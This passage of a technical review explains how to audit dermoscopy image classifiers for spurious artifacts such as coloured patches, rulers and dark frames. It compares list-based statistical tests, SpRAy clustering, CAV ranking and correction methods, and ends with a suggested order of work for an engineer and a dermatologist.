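| Feature | Melanoma predictors (9) | Seborrheic keratosis predictors (6) | Outputs of the 2019 design (8) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
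| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 | 22 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Asymmetry of the lesion | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Border of the lesion | 9 | 0 | 6 | 15 |
| Colours in the lesion | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Coloured patches gave the most consistent result, and all three tests agreed on them for 15 predictors. Reassuringly, the melanoma predictors use asymmetry and border, as doctors do, but they also use patches and age.

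The totals overstate the independent evidence. Some of the 15 melanoma and keratosis predictors differ only in how they combine the results for altered copies of an image, which doesn't require a new network. In their supplement, Reimers and colleagues give performance figures for three networks per diagnosis, so the 15 predictors probably come from six networks. The AUC was 85% to 89% for melanoma and 92% to 94% for seborrheic keratosis. The 2019 design reached only 80% for melanoma, because the winning team had used many more networks and larger ones.

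The paper reports a positive majority in 2 of 92 cases for the useless features. Its table shows a third, for symmetry about a random axis, but the rate is low either way. Both reported cases concern the image number, and they may not be false alarms. Images from one source have consecutive numbers in the archive, so the predictions of a classifier that responds to a clinic's camera could vary with the number. This would be a sign of an unlisted artifact, though the test wouldn't identify it.

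### What a list does well and what it leaves out

A list audit starts with a hypothesis that can turn out to be wrong, as it mostly did for sex. It gives a separate result for each feature, and the useless features can be used to estimate how often the tests give false positives. Nothing comparable exists for SpRAy on ISIC images. The tests also work for features that have no location in the image. Of the twelve features, only the patches occupy a region that a heatmap could highlight.

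A positive result on the partial correlation test doesn't show how much the feature matters. With 10,000 images, a feature can pass even if it explains less than 0.1% of the remaining variation. The partial correlation itself measures the strength of the relationship, but the published tables show only whether each test was positive. An auditor who repeats the procedure should also report the strength and test large effects using altered images.

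Someone also has to measure every feature on the list, and the measurement can capture something else. For skin colour, Reimers and colleagues used the 10 by 10 pixels in the top left corner, leaving out images where that corner was black. They reduced the pixel values to one number, the position along the direction in which the corners varied most. In the examples they looked at, low values corresponded to light skin. But the colour of the lamp would change the same pixels, so some of the 14 positive results for skin colour could reflect lighting.

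The patches have a similar problem, which the audit helps explain. Reimers and colleagues trace them to SONIC, an image collection from a study of moles in children, which explains why Nauta and colleagues found patches only beside benign lesions. For the patch test, Reimers and colleagues used the first 10,000 images in the ISIC archive, more than 9,000 of which come from SONIC. Benign images with patches therefore show children, while some without patches come from other collections. The two groups can differ in age, camera and lighting as well as in patches, so the feature isn't independent of the rest of the image. Nauta and colleagues' removal test largely avoids this problem.

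The most obvious limit of an audit that starts from a list is that it can't reveal unlisted artifacts. *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (Anders, Marinč and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason to use clustering. Reimers and colleagues also warn that datasets may contain many unknown biases.

Lists can also narrow what a field studies. Rieger and colleagues released outlines of the coloured patches with their work on correcting classifiers, and other researchers then used them. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) describes three groups that researchers traditionally compare in these data: cancerous images, non-cancerous images with a patch, and non-cancerous images without one. It acknowledges that the outlines don't specify every spurious correlation. A classifier could do equally well on all three groups and still use rulers.

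Clustering only partly solves this problem. People who inspect clusters recognise rulers more easily than a slight difference in sharpness, partly because they already know that rulers cause trouble.

### Who named each artifact first

If clustering finds unlisted artifacts, some of the artifacts it found should have been new. The dates mostly suggest otherwise.

The coloured patches are the most complicated case. Rieger and colleagues first posted *Interpretations are useful* in September 2019, before Anders and colleagues posted the first version of their SpRAy paper that December. The December version dealt with ImageNet, and the analysis of ISIC images appeared in a later version with a new title. But Rieger and colleagues also revised their paper, and Reimers and colleagues cite the October 2020 version for the patches, so the patches may not have been in the September 2019 version.

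Anders and colleagues never claimed to have discovered the patches. Reimers and colleagues also credit an overview of melanoma detection that Mishra and Celebi posted in January 2016. Rieger and colleagues' evidence came from the labels, since every image with a patch was benign. They detected the patches with hand-written rules, and heatmaps indicated that their network responded to the patches.

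Mikołajczyk and colleagues reported a cluster and a convincing insertion test for black frames in 2021, but Barata and colleagues had already suspected the frames after inspecting images manually. In 2018, a year before SpRAy, *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification* reported channels that responded to rulers. In August 2019, Winkler and colleagues published a study, cited in *Interpretations are useful*, on the association between surgical skin markings and a network's performance on melanoma.

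| Artifact | Named without clustering | Later found in clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patches | Mishra and Celebi (2016), according to Reimers and colleagues; Rieger and colleagues, using labels and colour rules | Pahde and colleagues (2023) |
| Black frames | Barata and colleagues, by manual inspection | Mikołajczyk and colleagues (2021) |
| Rulers | The 2018 study of channels; Bissoto and colleagues (2020), by annotation | Mikołajczyk and colleagues (2021), Yan and colleagues (2023), Pahde and colleagues (2025) |
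| Skin markers | Winkler and colleagues (2019), in a study of their effect | Only in synthetic images (Yan and colleagues, 2023) |

These are the earliest reports that the later papers cite, but older ones may exist. If they do, the case for clustering is even weaker.

The two remaining candidates from ISIC images are the natural black circle and the bluish tint. A black circle around the lesion leaves the corners of the picture dark, and dark corners were on Bissoto and colleagues' 2020 list, so an auditor with that list would probably have found it. The tint wasn't on the list, but it could be a real sign of melanoma.

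Better evidence of discovery comes from outside dermoscopy. One example is the padding strips on Lapuschkin and colleagues' aeroplane photographs. More recently, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) chose tissue images from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour, and wanted SpRAy to separate the images by hospital. In one version of the data, it instead grouped some images in which a black bar covered part of the tissue. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so a network could have learned to use it. They treat this grouping as a failure because it prevented them from finding the colour difference. It would have been useful to an auditor looking for unlisted artifacts, though Delzer and Bender didn't test whether the network relied on the bar.

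For skin lesion classifiers, discovery has so far added few new artifacts to the list. It has been more useful for showing which known artifacts a particular network treats distinctively, and for supplying the example images needed for an audit that starts from a list.

### From a few flagged images to labels for the whole dataset

A cluster might contain 30 images with an unfamiliar kind of ruler. To test for that ruler statistically, an auditor needs to know which of the other 25,000 images contain it. Pahde and colleagues describe a cycle for finding them:

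1. Take the flagged images as examples with the artifact, and other images as examples without it.
2. Train a CAV to separate the two groups.
3. Rank the other images by their CAV scores.
4. Have a person inspect the highest-ranking images and correct their labels.
5. Train the CAV again with the corrected labels, and repeat.

The scores normally come from activations, but an auditor can also calculate them from relevances. Relevances depend on the diagnosis being explained, so scores based on them can separate a feature's role as an artifact for one diagnosis from its role as valid evidence for another. A blue colour might be such a feature.

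The ranking saves the most time when the artifact is rare. The natural lens artifact appears in only 795 of the ISIC 2019 images, so someone who inspected 500 random images would expect to find about 16 that contain it. If 60% of the 500 top-ranked images contained it, they would find 300 by inspecting those instead.

To measure how well concept activation vectors (CAVs) rank images, Pahde and colleagues trained them at different layers of a VGG-16 and a ResNet50 and used them to score unseen test images. The artifacts were coloured patches, rulers and the inserted black circle in ISIC images, timestamps on endoscopy images, and pacemakers and altered brightness in chest X-rays. CAVs generally ranked the images better than the single channel that had worked best on a validation set.

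The best layer depended on the artifact. CAVs from late layers could find pacemakers, but those from early layers failed. An auditor can choose the layer by keeping some of the flagged images out of training and checking where they rank.

Pahde and colleagues plot both the AUC and the average precision, and average precision is more informative for a rare artifact. Suppose a cut-off catches 90% of the 795 images with the lens artifact and wrongly includes 10% of the others. Despite these seemingly good rates, it would return about 716 images with the artifact and 2,454 without it, so more than three quarters of the results would be wrong. Average precision falls when images without the artifact rank near the top, which is the part of the ranking that a person will inspect.

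They partly expose a weakness in their own evaluation. For natural artifacts, they compared the rankings with existing labels, which had missed some of the rulers. A high-ranking image with an unlabelled ruler counts as an error in the published scores, so these rankings may be better than the scores suggest.

The cycle can also miss part of an artifact. If all the flagged images show a white ruler, the CAV may give low scores to images with black rulers, and nobody will inspect them. Checking a random sample of low-ranking images helps. If none of 300 contains the artifact, it is probably present in fewer than 1% of the rest, although that could still be almost 200 images out of 20,000.

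### Finding the artifact within each image

Some tests and corrections need the artifact's position as well as the label. Pahde and colleagues get the position from masks based on CAV heatmaps, as they did in *Reveal to Revise*. In the 2025 experiments, they checked these positions against artifacts they had inserted, whose exact pixels they knew.

They used two measures. One is the share of relevance inside the true area. The other is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the computed mask $M$ with the true mask $G$:

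$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}$$

The measures can give conflicting results. If the artifact covers 4,000 pixels and the computed mask covers 800 of those pixels and no others, all the relevance in the mask falls on the artifact, but the IoU is 0.20.

The IoU for the black circle on ISIC images was low at every layer because the networks responded mainly to the circle's edge, not the whole black area. Early layers worked best for the circle, and middle layers worked best for the timestamps on endoscopy images. The best layer for locating an artifact wasn't always the best for finding images that contained it.

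A mask that covers only an edge of a dark rim is good enough to show a person where to look, but using it to remove the artifact would leave most of the black area in the picture. An auditor would do better to outline dark rims with a simple brightness rule and keep CAV masks for compact objects such as patches.

Labels for whole images may also be more useful than masks when it comes to correcting the classifier. Pahde and colleagues compared several corrections on the ResNet50 that had learned to use the inserted circle:

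| Correction | What it needs | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the circle on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 87% | 28% |
| Penalty for sensitivity to pixels in the mask (RRR) | Masks | 84% | 51% |
| Removing the CAV direction (P-ClArC) | Image labels | 82% | 59% |
| The same, only for images that seem to contain the circle | Image labels | 87% | 60% |
| Penalty for sensitivity to the CAV direction (RR-ClArC) | Image labels | 86% | 76% |

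The method that used exact masks improved accuracy least on images with the circle. The methods ranked in the same order in the endoscopy experiment, with 82% for the mask penalty and 92% to 96% for the others. Both experiments used inserted artifacts with known labels, so they show how well the corrections can work when the labels are correct.

### Using clusters directly as labels

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could supply the group labels that many corrections need, where a group is a combination of a class and the presence or absence of the artifact. If so, an auditor could skip the CAV and the ranking and label every image by its cluster.

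They used five image collections, none of them from dermoscopy:

- artificial squares, with the brightness of the background as the artifact
- faces labelled as smiling or not, with a more or less opaque watermark
- faces labelled as blond or not, with gender as the misleading feature
- breast cancer tissue from two hospitals with different colouring
- ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the misleading feature

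For every artifact except the follicles, Delzer and Bender made two versions with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the artifact appeared in 2% of one class and 98% of the other. In the asymmetric version, it appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other. Every rare group had 10 images, eight for training and two for validation. They chose this difficult setting because medical datasets are often small and strongly biased.

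SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine versions. It failed on both versions with blond hair, where the clusters often followed the colour of the background instead of gender. For the groups with only 10 images, their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Data | Images placed in the rare group | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark foreground | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright foreground | 11 | 9 |
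| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 9 |
| Watermark, symmetric, not smiling | 30 | 6 |
| Watermark, symmetric, smiling | 12 | 7 |
| Tissue, symmetric, cancer | 11 | 8 |
| Tissue, asymmetric, cancer | 11 | 9 |

(The tissue data in the symmetric version don't count among the five, because SpRAy gave no usable labels for the healthy class.)

In the worst of these cases, only six of the 30 images in the cluster (20%) belonged there. That is a serious problem for someone who uses the cluster as a label, but much less so for someone who wants starting examples, because they could look through all 30 images in a minute or two and keep the correct ones.

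However, these results depended on much skilled work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, except occasionally with DBSCAN, so Delzer and Bender drew most clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They tried many layers and settings, and they knew which artifact they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results. Clear heatmaps didn't guarantee good clusters, and for the squares some unattractive heatmaps clustered very well.

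They then corrected the networks twice, once with the true labels and once with the labels from SpRAy. They measured average group accuracy, which gives each group the same weight however few images it has. Averaging their results over the five usable versions gives these gains in percentage points:

| Correction | Gain with true labels | Gain with SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer on equal groups (DFR) | 5.9 | 2.0 |
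| Giving more weight to groups with high error (Group DRO) | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| P-ClArC | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 15.4 | 12.1 |

Three of the four methods therefore kept much of their benefit with imperfect labels. But the averages leave out the versions where SpRAy failed, and individual results varied widely. On the follicles, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels and lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy labels. On the symmetric squares, it did 7 points better with SpRAy labels than with true ones, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. Delzer and Bender blame the validation data, which has too few images per rare group (two) to choose settings reliably.

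A fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needed no group labels and gained 21.3 points on average over the same versions. It generates altered images that change the classifier's prediction, and an expert judges whether the true class has changed as well. If it hasn't, the classifier has responded to something irrelevant, and the altered image joins the training data with its original label. This could suit unlisted artifacts, but it takes a lot of expert time. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each original, so a dataset of 1,000 images requires 4,000 judgements. They used an unbiased network in place of the expert, and training such a network normally requires the balanced data that an auditor lacks.

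ISIC data are easier in that many artifacts occur in hundreds or thousands of images instead of 10, but several artifacts are present at once, which adds difficulty. Cluster labels are probably best treated as a rough draft that someone corrects through the ranking cycle.

### An order of work when expert time is short

Suppose an auditor has a classifier for the eight diagnoses in ISIC 2019, an engineer for two weeks, and a dermatologist for four hours. The dermatologist's time is the main constraint, so the engineer should first do all the work that doesn't need medical knowledge.

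1. Test the known list. The engineer collects existing labels for patches, rulers, ink, hair, gel and dark corners, along with age, sex and image source. For each one, they run conditional dependence tests on held-out images and record the strength of the effect. They include a few useless features to estimate the rate of false alarms. This takes none of the dermatologist's time.

2. Cluster each diagnosis separately. The engineer starts with pooled latent relevances and uses input heatmaps as a second view. They compare every cluster with the list and with the image source. If 90% of a cluster's images have a ruler, and rulers are already on the list, the dermatologist doesn't need to see it.

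3. Show the dermatologist the unexplained clusters. With three per diagnosis and three minutes for each, this takes 72 minutes. The dermatologist describes what the images share and sorts the clusters into irrelevant features, possible signs of disease, and unclear cases. The engineer should include some of the largest clusters, because a common artifact may not stand apart.

4. Choose no more than three suspects and find more examples. A feature that is common, strongly linked to one diagnosis and medically irrelevant comes first. The engineer trains a CAV for each suspect and corrects the labels of the top-ranked images. Anyone can recognise a ruler, so the dermatologist is only needed for ambiguous features such as a tint. At 10 seconds each, 200 difficult images take about 33 minutes.

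5. Test the suspects on altered images. The engineer inserts and removes each artifact, with the controls described earlier. The dermatologist checks 100 edited images for damage to the lesion, which takes about 25 minutes at 15 seconds each.

6. Add the confirmed artifacts to the list. The engineer keeps the corrected labels and runs the tests from step 1 again whenever the classifier or its training data change. A new classifier needs new CAVs, because its activations will differ, but the image labels remain valid.

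The dermatologist has now spent about 130 minutes, which leaves 110 for a second look at unclear clusters or for checking the classifier after a correction. An auditor with less time should start with the known list, because labels already exist for many of its artifacts and the coloured patches alone can change a large share of diagnoses. The auditor should spend a larger share of the time on clustering when the images come from a new clinic or device, where a list based on older ISIC images is least likely to be complete.
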